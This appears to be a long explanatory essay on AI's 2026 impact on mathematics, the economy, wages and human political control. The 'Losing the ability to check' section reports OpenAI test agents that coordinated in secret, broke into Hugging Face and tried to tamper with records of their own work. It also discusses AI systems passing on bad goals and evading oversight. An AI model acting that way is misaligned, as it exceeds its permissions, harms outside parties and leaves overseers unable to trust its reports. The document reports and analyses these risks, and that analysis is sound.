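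Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so people check AI's output with more AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of the software developers it studied used AI to understand changes or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% had it draft comments that a person then handled, and 13% to 23% let it comment on its own. Developers also spent effort checking the AI's comments. For routine work, human checking seems likely to end once AI makes fewer mistakes than its reviewers introduce, but it could last much longer where mistakes are rare but disastrous.

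People have remained more useful for choosing what to work on. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026), a paper on finding the weakest points in a network, includes a proof that its author already had for one special kind of network before GPT-6 Astra extended it to all networks. Another part of the paper began when a remark by a colleague, Paweł Gawrychowski, led the author to wonder whether an existing method could solve a different problem. Astra quickly worked out part of the answer and identified the main obstacle. Claude Opus 5.5 then did most of the translation of the proofs into Lean, and Astra reviewed the result.

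AI can also give people a wider range of problems to choose from. *AI and Chiral Fermions*, a blog post, describes a physics paper by Nathaniel Craig, a visiting researcher at OpenAI who had apparently never published on its subject. Craig proposed the strategy and revised it over several rounds with Astra and outside experts, and Astra led the final proof. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces a letter in which Alpöge similarly describes guiding Claude to the right setting before it "far outpaced" him near the end. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

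It is hard to tell how much the jockeys contributed, since nobody ran the same AI models without them. OpenAI's model usually needed no such guidance for the problems in its October release, but mathematicians had already judged those problems worth solving, so the release doesn't show that AI can find worthwhile problems. Machines could learn to guess which approach will work, but people have the final say on which results they want, however capable machines become. Customers have that kind of say too, though, and stating a preference may take only a few minutes.

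Explaining is the role machines did worst at in 2026. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł objected that mathematics is about why something is true, and that the proof doesn't explain why.

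The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked since about 2009 on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. When OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in October, Moshkovitz found the paper unreadable without AI help. After studying it for several weeks with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, Moshkovitz was giving talks to give other researchers a mental map of the proof.

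According to Aaronson, Anthropic paid the computer scientists Virginia Williams and Josh Alman to write a readable explanation of two algorithms its model had found. Anthropic evidently thought human explanation was worth paying for, though it may also have wanted good relations with mathematicians.

AI was already helping Moshkovitz to read the proof, and it will probably get better at explaining. Aaronson argues that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could find many new uses for them, some of them practical, and that this is a reason to keep human understanding central. He adds that this doesn't apply to anyone happy to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. If AI can do both, progress no longer requires human understanding, though people may still want it for its own sake, as they still enjoy chess.

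STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires authors to have this kind of understanding. Its *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI lets authors solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, and that such authors may be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers. The organisers also feared a surge in submissions. The two previous conferences received about 800 each, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list showed 1,665 in November.

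For 2027, STOC allows each author to be listed on at most five papers, which are public and not anonymous. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it, but STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the work. An author must also record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. They also allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

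A correct and important theorem could therefore fail because its author can't explain it. The rule is reasonable for a conference that exists partly so researchers can meet and learn from one another. A company that only wants to use the theorem has no reason to apply it.

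## What would happen to growth and wages if human thinking lost its market value?

If companies across the economy stopped needing human thinking, they would eventually stop paying for it, but output would not necessarily soar, nor would wages necessarily collapse. Cheap machine thinking adds little to output if most of what people buy also depends on work that machines can't do. And people can earn good wages long after machines surpass them, as long as the computing power needed to replace them is expensive.

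### Why free thinking might only double output

Suppose an economy makes everything from two kinds of work, thinking (*T*) and manual work (*M*), and its output is their harmonic mean:

output = 2 ÷ (1/*T* + 1/*M*)

With 50 units each of thinking and manual work, output is 50. If AI makes thinking free and unlimited, 1/*T* falls to zero and output rises to 2*M*, which is 100. Output only doubles because manual work is the bottleneck: every product still needs it, and its supply hasn't grown.

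The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula for what happens when machines make part of an economy's work free:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*))

Here *s* is the share of spending that used to go to that work. The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), measures how easily plenty of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. If *σ* is 0, plenty of one kind can't make up for a shortage of another at all. If *σ* is 1 or more, output becomes infinite as soon as any of the work is free and unlimited. In the harmonic mean example, *s* and *σ* are both one half.

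This is how many times larger output becomes:

| Share of spending on the work that becomes free | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so perfect automatic programming would by itself hardly change total output. Jones and Tonetti try a share of one third for all the work a person could do remotely at a computer. With their preferred *σ* of 0.3, an unlimited, free supply of this work would make the country less than a fifth richer.

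That result depends heavily on *σ*, which nobody has measured for an economy where AI does most of the thinking. Its value may be higher in the long run, because people find ways around a shortage. A hospital can't use extra diagnoses in place of a surgeon's hands, but cheap, early diagnosis might reduce the number of patients who need surgery.

The formula also treats the displaced thinkers as idle. If they all took up manual work and were as good at it as the people already doing it, *M* would rise to 100 and output to 200, four times the original level instead of twice.

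### When growth still explodes

A 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones allows for both slow and explosive growth. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, bottlenecks may hold growth back, but growth can still explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti fitted a similar model to American history to see how long that might take. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation therefore came from moving more tasks from people to machines. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the old ones, the private sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. With a *σ* of 0.1, the figure is 57%. Both figures are rough, because the paper is a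 preliminary draft and its history of automation comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when.

In the long run, the model can go three ways:

- If some essential tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.
- If machines eventually do everything, output depends only on machines, which can produce more and better machines, and growth explodes.
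- If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, growth may or may not explode.

When the human share never quite reaches zero, the outcome depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi):

Φ ≈ (*h* + *x* ÷ (1 − *σ*)) ÷ *g*

Here *h* is how fast people improve at their own tasks, *x* is how fast the set of human tasks shrinks, and *g* is the economy's initial growth rate. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Jones and Tonetti set *h* at 0.5% a year and *g* at 3%. If automation continues at its historical pace in American business, *x* is 1.7% and Φ is just under 1. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, *x* is 4% and Φ is about 2.

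At the historical pace, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration. At the computer industry's pace, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This can't happen in a real economy, but growth could be extraordinary before something outside the model stopped it.

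At the historical pace, the three long-run paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth statistics could therefore look ordinary for decades even in an economy heading for an explosion.

History is a weak guide to *x* if AI departs from past trends. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers there, because automation may come sooner than Jones allows for. An intelligence explosion that quickly produced general AI and capable robots would push *x* far above either of the two rates, but one that produced only better AI researchers would barely change it.

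The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a calmer conclusion from a bolder starting point. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all work, including science, given enough computing power. Growth then settles at:

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/*β*)

As in the equations for AI research, *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If computing power grows by 10% a year and *β* is 1, output grows by 20% a year, ten times the usual American rate. This growth doesn't accelerate because Restrepo assumes that computing power grows at a constant rate. If a richer economy could build chip factories and power stations faster and faster, growth in both computing power and output would accelerate. Whether full automation causes an explosion therefore depends partly on how fast the physical economy can expand.

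The bottlenecks that delay growth do not delay harm in the same way. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. A system that is superhuman only at software engineering might likewise add little to national income. Someone could still use it to attack the financial system, because disabling one essential part is enough to stop a system that depends on it.

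### Automating research or automating everything

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that many AI company leaders are wrong to expect most of AI's benefits to come through research. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute about a fifth of that growth (0.4 percentage points) to public and private research. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest came from better management, practice and the spread of know-how.

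American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A company whose AI can do both research and ordinary work will usually have far more to gain from selling the ordinary work. Erdil and Barnett calculate that, even if all growth in overall efficiency came from research, a 1% rise in research spending would raise output by about 0.3%, while a 1% rise in labour would raise it by about 0.6%.

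Those figures come from a world in which researchers are scarce, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if the supply of research labour rose a thousandfold, as it might in an intelligence explosion. Erdil and Barnett accept that AI that could do all research but no other work would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, a historic change for an economy that grows by 2%.

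An explosion confined to AI research would have a much smaller direct effect, because hardly anyone buys AI research for its own sake. The research raises output when the resulting systems do other work, such as designing drugs or running warehouses. Erdil and Barnett also doubt that the research loop would get far without more chips for experiments. If researchers and experiments each accounted for half of the cost and *σ* were 0.7, an estimate they cite for labour and capital in American manufacturing, unlimited free researchers would speed up progress only about fivefold.

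They expect AI to take over much ordinary work before it can do a researcher's whole job. They judged that only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do need only abstract reasoning. The others involve tasks such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. But AI researchers don't prepare tissue samples, so this is better evidence about medicine than about an intelligence explosion.

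A response on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, gives several reasons why AI research could be automated early. AI researchers earn so much that replacing them would be worth the money even if the replacement is expensive to run. One brilliant research idea can also make up for many bad ones, while a successful surgery can't make up for botched ones. The field also has few regulations.

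So far, events fit this order better. Anthropic estimates that AI was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper with analysis mostly from June, found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. But even if AI transforms its own field first, Erdil and Barnett could still be right that most of its economic value will come from ordinary work, once it spreads there.

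### The cost of a replacement

If machines can do a person's job equally well, no employer has reason to pay that person more than the machines would cost. Restrepo expresses this cost in computing power, and cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. Suppose that replacing a worker takes the same computing power, and that a chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second rents for $2 an hour. The most an employer would pay the worker is then between $20 and $2,000 an hour. If better software cuts the computation needed by a factor of 100, the range falls to between 20 cents and $20.

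The low end seems more realistic. Restrepo puts the world's total computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, enough to match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Yet if Chan and colleagues are right, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. Replacing a person's work may therefore take far less computation than copying a brain. The cost of AI has also been falling quickly.

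In Restrepo's model, wages never reach zero. Chips that do one job can't do another at the same time, so a worker who saves ten chip-hours is worth whatever those chip-hours can produce elsewhere. But workers' share of national income becomes tiny as companies build more chips. It is at most half when chips can do as much work as all people together, and at most 1% when they can do 99 times as much.

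A tiny share of an enormous economy could still be a good income, and Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If some workers moved to a place without AI and produced everything as they used to, they would earn their old wages. In a competitive economy, workers as a group can't earn less than that alongside AI, because otherwise the economy would produce more by sending some of them to the place without it.

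This argument is clever but needs strong assumptions. The workers in the AI-free zone would need land, energy and materials, and AI companies might outbid them for all three. Restrepo acknowledges this and answers that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, wages and land income combined would still rise, though that wouldn't help a tenant who owned no land. The result also concerns total wages, so nurses could gain while accountants lose most of their income.

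### When comparative advantage protects wages

Economists often answer fears about automation with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, according to which two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a chip can draft 100 contracts or write 10 lesson plans, while a person can draft one contract or write one lesson plan. The chip is much better at both, but it gives up 10 contracts for each lesson plan it writes, while the person gives up only one. So the person should write lesson plans.

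How much the person earns depends on the hourly rent of a chip. If there are enough chips to do both kinds of work and a chip rents for $2 an hour, competition pushes the price of a contract down to 2 cents and a lesson plan to 20 cents. The person then earns 20 cents an hour, which is ten times what contracts would pay, so the principle is correct, but nobody can live on that wage. If chips are so scarce that they rent for $500 an hour, a lesson plan costs $50 and the person earns $50 an hour.

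Comparative advantage protects wages only while there is too little computing power for all the valuable work it could do. That shortage might last for years if demand for AI grows faster than chip production. Otherwise, the most that employers will pay people falls as chips become cheaper to build and run.

Restrepo also argues that AI would not leave any essential work to people alone. As computing power grows, AI's output grows with it, while people's output stays roughly fixed. An essential task done only by people would soon hold back everything else. It would then be worth using chips for that task too, even if they were relatively bad at it.

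### Work that might stay with people

Restrepo calls such essential tasks bottleneck work. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people, science and national security. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without becoming ever more valuable. Examples might be crafts, hospitality, literature and the work of academic economists.

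In his model, machines take over all the bottleneck work in the long run, though people may continue to do some of it beside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but this doesn't bring rising wages. Pottery, for example, would stay human only because potters cost less than the computing power needed to replace them, so somebody would automate it if their pay rose above that cost.

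This conclusion depends on the assumption that enough computing power can replace a human. Restrepo applies it even to therapy, asking whether you would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI team knew you perfectly. Some people would, and if customers want a person because it is a person, no amount of computing power can replace one. Pay for that work could then rise with customers' incomes. People still pay to watch human chess players, but very few players make a living from it.

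For people alive today, the transition to full automation may matter more than the end state. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines gradually take over more complex ones. If the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit and automation is slow enough, people always have enough to do and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation displaces workers faster than investment creates work for them.

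Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of transition. If automation is limited by computing power, machines take over tasks gradually, workers move to the tasks that remain, and pay changes smoothly. If it is limited by knowledge of how to automate, pay can jump. A bookkeeper whose routine entries are automated might earn more for a while by settling disputes with the tax office, because there is suddenly more of that work and only people can do it. When machines learn to do that too, the bookkeeper has no other work to move to, and pay drops at once to what it costs to have a machine do the job.

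An intelligence explosion in software could displace workers gradually or abruptly. If the new systems can do every job but need a lot of computing power, companies will first use them where they save the most money per chip, and other workers will have time to adjust. If better software also makes the systems cheap to run, they could take over the last human tasks in many occupations at about the same time.

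### When could AI manage without people's hands?

Restrepo assumes that AI can do physical work by controlling machines. That is reasonable for the very long run, but a system that can do all of an architect's thinking still can't lay a brick. For some years at least, people might still be paid for physical work after human thinking had lost its market value.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate a question close to how long this would last. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a system of AI, robots, mines, factories and power stations that could keep growing if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of never happening. His middle estimate is 50 years.

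Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robot bodies. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots aren't very useful mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough, so better AI should make them useful. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot with a worn elbow motor has to go back to the factory.

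Repairs affect wages directly, because the cost of a robot caps a manual worker's pay just as the cost of chips caps an accountant's. A robot that costs $50,000 and lasts 10,000 hours would cost $5 an hour before electricity, less than most manual workers earn in rich countries. If it also needed a $5,000 repair after every 100 hours of work, it would cost $55 an hour, and many human workers would be cheaper.

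Lee also points to tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the factories could take decades. Cotra replies that companies have a strong motive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work much of it out by trial and error. Lee's point is stronger for the near future, because trial and error in a chip factory is slow and expensive.

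Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, with a person nearby for the rest. For example, a robot bolted to the floor might assemble parts that a person carries to it. These people can't all be in one place, because a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. Cotra can imagine an AI civilisation that needs only thousands of people, while Lee thinks it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions.

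In the harmonic mean example, manual workers' pay quadruples when thinking becomes free. At first, 50 thinkers and 50 manual workers share an output of 50, so each gets half a unit. Once thinking is free, the manual workers produce 100 units and earn two each. The thinkers can take up manual work for the same pay, because the example has no other scarce resource. In reality, plumbers need vans, tools and buildings to work on. If many former lawyers became plumbers, they would all have to share these resources, and pay would fall.

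Training usually protects skilled trades from such a crowd, but AI could weaken that protection. Lee believes AI could in theory run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, at least a decade before robots can do everything. Electricians are paid partly for thinking, such as working out which wire to cut, and a newcomer could get that instruction from AI through an earpiece. Demand for manual work could then raise unskilled labourers' pay while experienced electricians earned less. Work that takes practised hands, such as surgery or fine carpentry, would be harder to learn this way.

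Employers expect a shift towards physical work. According to IT-Online's *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (2026), a World Economic Forum survey forecasts 12 million more agricultural workers, 10 million more construction workers and 8 million more nurses by 2032. But employers attribute the largest net gains to population growth and changes in energy, and only a small net gain to AI. The forecast does not cover pay.

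### Jobs and output in late 2026

The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005 to 2019 trend would predict, according to a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer people rather than dismissing existing staff.

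This may be an early effect of AI, but the report's researchers warn that higher interest rates and a correction after excessive pandemic hiring may also explain part of the gap. The timing supports their caution, because the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the losses in the main white-collar industries from late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just been released and no AI system could do most office jobs.

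European data link the slowdown more closely to AI. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports on a study by the credit insurer Coface and a research group, which compared French job vacancies across occupations within each industry. For every 10 percentage points of additional exposure to AI, growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's launch was 12.4% lower. The figure was 10.8% in Germany and 10.2% in Sweden. The French study found no significant relationship before the launch, and experienced workers seemed to be affected about as much as beginners. This is better evidence than a national trend, because a slump in a whole industry can't explain differences within it. But it doesn't prove that AI was the cause, because companies may have hired too many people in the exposed occupations.

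Even if AI caused the entire American gap, the gap would not show that human thinking is obsolete. Employers still pay about 31.9 million white-collar workers, roughly 95% of the number the old trend predicts, and they would not if those workers' thinking added less than it cost. If AI helps nine people do the work of ten, one job disappears, but the other nine become more productive.

AI's effect on output is small so far and comes mostly from spending on AI, not from using it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the data-centre boom. Building and equipping the data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment. The accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%, because shareholders feel richer and spend more.

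Data centres would have raised GDP in this way even if nobody had found a use for them. Furman's calculation leaves out productivity, and he sees only small and debatable signs that AI has improved it. Carollo and colleagues likewise find that most of the recent rise in American productivity growth began before generative AI had spread. They expect most of the transition is still to come.

A small effect on GDP wouldn't rule out obsolescence either. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation with a *σ* of 0.3, unlimited free thinking raises output by less than a fifth, even though nobody would pay for human thinking. Pay would be a better indicator. If human thinking were losing its market value, wages in the most exposed jobs should fall towards the cost of running AI, and employers should turn applicants away even when they offer to work for less. Missing jobs and data-centre spending don't show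 whether either is happening.

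## What would happen to human control and political power?

People whose thinking has lost its market value may lose political influence along with their pay. Ordinary people currently have influence partly because governments and companies need their work, and they can refuse to do it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies once that need disappears, even if no AI system ever rebels. The argument depends on machines replacing human labour, not on an intelligence explosion, though an explosion would leave people less time to respond.

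### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues offer two reasons why economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want. People influence these institutions deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies. The institutions also stop working if they neglect the people who run them. How much this dependence matters is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it.

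The people who make things are mostly also the people who buy them. A nurse can buy coffee because a hospital needs her work, and a café sells it because people like her can pay. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. If AI did the work, most of that 60% would by default go to whoever owned the AI, and companies would earn less from making what nurses want.

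States need people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. A government that badly mistreats its population risks a revolt, and its own soldiers may refuse to put the revolt down. Kulveit and colleagues also credit this dependence with much of the spread of schools and political rights. Their examples are South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments had to invest in public education.

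Harmful ideologies have also depended on people to spread them, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems came to write and pass on most of what people read, an ideology could keep spreading even if it ruined its followers.

A loss of influence in one area can cause losses in others. Companies that replace their workers with AI grow richer, and can then lobby against laws that would slow the replacement. People might live better than ever but make fewer of the decisions that matter, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get even necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

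How much automation it takes to end people's influence over the state depends on the kind of influence. A state can do without people's taxes only once AI has replaced most of their work, which takes general AI or a very large collection of specialised systems. Doing without their consent takes much less, because surveillance software and autonomous weapons can both be narrow. A government might therefore stop fearing a revolt long before it stopped needing workers. In that case, workers could still strike, but they could no longer credibly threaten to revolt if the strike failed.

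### States that live on oil

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its citizens. Such states often raise ordinary people's living standards less than more diverse economies do, a pattern known as the resource curse. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago expects AI to have a similar effect. Governments and companies that earn their money from AI would get no return on education, salaries or welfare, so they would stop paying for them. The essay series of the same name, which grew out of this argument, predicts that powerful actors will "no longer have an incentive to care about regular people".

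Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's work. If it closed the universities and people's earnings eventually fell by a quarter, it would lose $20 billion a year. If only $5 billion came from those taxes, it would lose $1.25 billion, and closing the universities might save more than that.

Norway shows that oil doesn't have to ruin a democracy. It was a democracy well before it found oil, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. That suggests countries with strong institutions could cope much better than others. But Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army, so it doesn't show whether a democracy would survive if the state no longer needed its people's work.

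Zvi agrees with Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion but doubts that taxes matter so much. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he argues that ordinary people's influence comes mostly from what they could do if pushed too far, such as rebelling or refusing to work. If he is right, people would keep some of their power as long as machines couldn't replace their physical labour, even if nobody needed their thinking.

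### Votes, shares and laws

People would still have the vote, but no democracy has ever had an electorate whose only power was the vote. Pensioners do little paid work, and democracies treat them fairly well because so many of them vote. However, the governments that pay their pensions also need their children and grandchildren to work, and employ human police who would hesitate to attack pensioners.

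Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and explain existing law. Voters could still remove a government, which would be a lot of power if somebody enforced the result.

Others expect ownership to protect people. According to Zvi, the economist Tyler Cowen responded to *Gradual Disempowerment* by assuming that people will own every AI system and therefore control it. Zvi replies that many owners will let their systems run unsupervised because supervision is slow, and that owners who keep supervising will be outcompeted. Ownership can already bring income without control. For example, someone with a pension fund may own a small part of a thousand companies without knowing what any of them is doing.

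Ownership also protects only those who have it. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre suggests that governments could tax AI companies and invest some of the money in a fund that holds the companies' shares and pays everyone dividends. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such redistribution makes people depend on the state for their income, which gives it more power over them just when it needs them less. Individually owned shares would be harder to take away than a yearly payment, but their owners would still need courts willing to protect them.

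The law has a similar weakness because it depends on human judges and officials to interpret it and human police to enforce it. AI systems might also write laws too complicated for anyone to follow without AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require AI systems to obey the law. A military AI system could then refuse an illegal order, as a human soldier can. This would preserve an important check on power if someone other than the commander could verify how the system behaved.

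Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, human oversight of important decisions, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They admit that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Zvi especially doubts that human oversight would work, because people who don't understand a decision and know they are delaying it will probably just approve it.

These replies suggest that people should secure protections such as votes, shares and laws while governments and companies still need people, although none shows that these protections must fail.

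### Relying on AI to keep up

People may reluctantly hand over decisions to AI because they can't compete otherwise. Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, by Ajeya Cotra, compares this to police officers needing cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need AI to find and repair security flaws before attackers with AI can use them. Auditors may need it to catch AI-assisted fraud, which could be subtler, faster and much more common than fraud is today.

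People become obsolete when they add only delay, not when they merely need AI to do their work. Police officers who depend on cars, for example, still do police work. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and invest money better than any competitor whose people work alongside AI. Because human involvement would only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop taking part.

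Suppose two shipping companies each make $10 million a year while people approve every contract. If only one lets AI sign contracts by itself, it makes $15 million and its slower rival makes $4 million. If both do, competition lowers prices and each makes $9 million. Each company earns more by dropping human approval, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if neither dropped it. A law requiring human approval would solve the problem, unless a foreign competitor could ignore it.

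This reliance would also give the leading AI company a great deal of power. If a country could defend its banks and hospitals only with that company's latest system, the company could threaten to withhold it. Competing suppliers or a downloadable system that was nearly as good would weaken that threat.

### Losing the ability to check

As AI takes over AI research, people could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems, according to Chan and colleagues. Someone who writes a training program line by line may notice that a test passes for the wrong reason. If AI writes both the program and the test, and then reports that everything works, people have little reason to check how the test passed.

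Expertise disappears more slowly but is harder to replace. Suppose a laboratory has 100 experienced researchers, loses 10% of them each year and stops hiring beginners because AI does beginners' work. After seven years it has 48 left. If it then needs more people to check its systems, it will have to spend years training them. Skills could disappear even sooner, because few people will spend years learning work they expect machines to do.

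A company could keep its researchers in practice by having them regularly repeat some of the AI's work by hand, much as airlines train pilots in simulators for rare emergencies. This would cost money and produce nothing new, so companies in a close race would be tempted to drop it. AI can also help people understand its work, as it already does for mathematicians, but those people then rely on AI for part of the checking.

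According to Chan and colleagues, researchers don't yet know how to make AI oversee other AI reliably, and recent systems have become harder to oversee. A system with bad goals could secretly pass them on to the successors it helps build. Developers also can't assume that separate AI systems will check each other independently. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their own work.

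In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Cotra describes the resulting dilemma for AI companies, whose safety plans increasingly depend on AI. Having people check everything slows the work down, but checking less may give the systems the power to take over. To avoid both problems, developers need good evidence that they can trust an AI checker, and someone has to be able to judge that evidence without relying on the checker.

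### Checks on power

Courts, parliaments and rival states can restrain one another only while none can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre the rest. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could end that balance.

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally within a country currently needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or expose the plot. If a plot needs 1,000 officers and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real conspirators influence one another, but automation clearly removes many of the people who could refuse or expose the plot.

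An intelligence explosion could turn one country's small lead in military research into a decisive one, perhaps first in cyberwarfare. A rival that expected this might attack to prevent it, possibly before anyone had built the system that would cause the explosion.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that power might not become so concentrated, because discoveries may spread and AI could help defenders more than attackers in some fields. They want governments to buy AI tools that help their branches check one another, and to publish information about the AI systems they use. Citizens would also need timely access to AI good enough to detect and challenge unlawful government actions.

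### AI research first, or everything at once?

Chan and colleagues note that society would have more time to respond if AI became superhuman in a few fields long before it did so in general. Governments could prepare for one new danger at a time. Most people would also keep their jobs for longer, so they could still strike, and governments would still depend on their taxes.

But the extra time helps only if people know they have it. AI companies use new systems internally before they release them, so outsiders might not see how much research AI is doing until a few companies have far more research capacity than anyone else.

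If general AI came first, job losses would warn the public of the danger, but they would also weaken the people who might want to object. People would keep more of their power if narrow AI came first, but they might not see why they need to use it.

Reporting rules would help most on the narrow path. If AI companies had to disclose how much of their research AI was doing, the public could respond while governments and employers still needed people. On the general path, employment and wage figures would already show much of the change, so votes and property rights would matter more than disclosure.

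### Would keeping AI narrow prevent an explosion?

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that governments prevent anyone from building AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would still allow "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these properties or has them only to a limited degree. The first three systems below are his examples of fairly safe AI. The fourth is a harder case for his proposal:

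| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding program | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo | Low | Low | High |
| Automated AI researcher | High | Low or high, depending on the skills research needs | High |

If AI research takes general judgement, an automated researcher has all three properties and Aguirre's central ban covers it. If AI research is a fairly narrow skill, the system has only two, and the ban wouldn't apply, though Aguirre says such systems carry more risk and need major efforts to manage. He also thinks that AI as good as human researchers at AI research would probably lead to a runaway increase in capability, so a limit on breadth alone could permit a system that sets off an intelligence explosion.

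Dividing the work would create a similar gap. Aguirre would allow people to combine limited systems into a larger one that is both highly general and highly capable, as long as it stays under strict human control. Drexler's research services could form such a combination. Human control would slow them down, because Aguirre wants people to be centrally involved and to make the key decisions, so an automated research loop could go no faster than those people.

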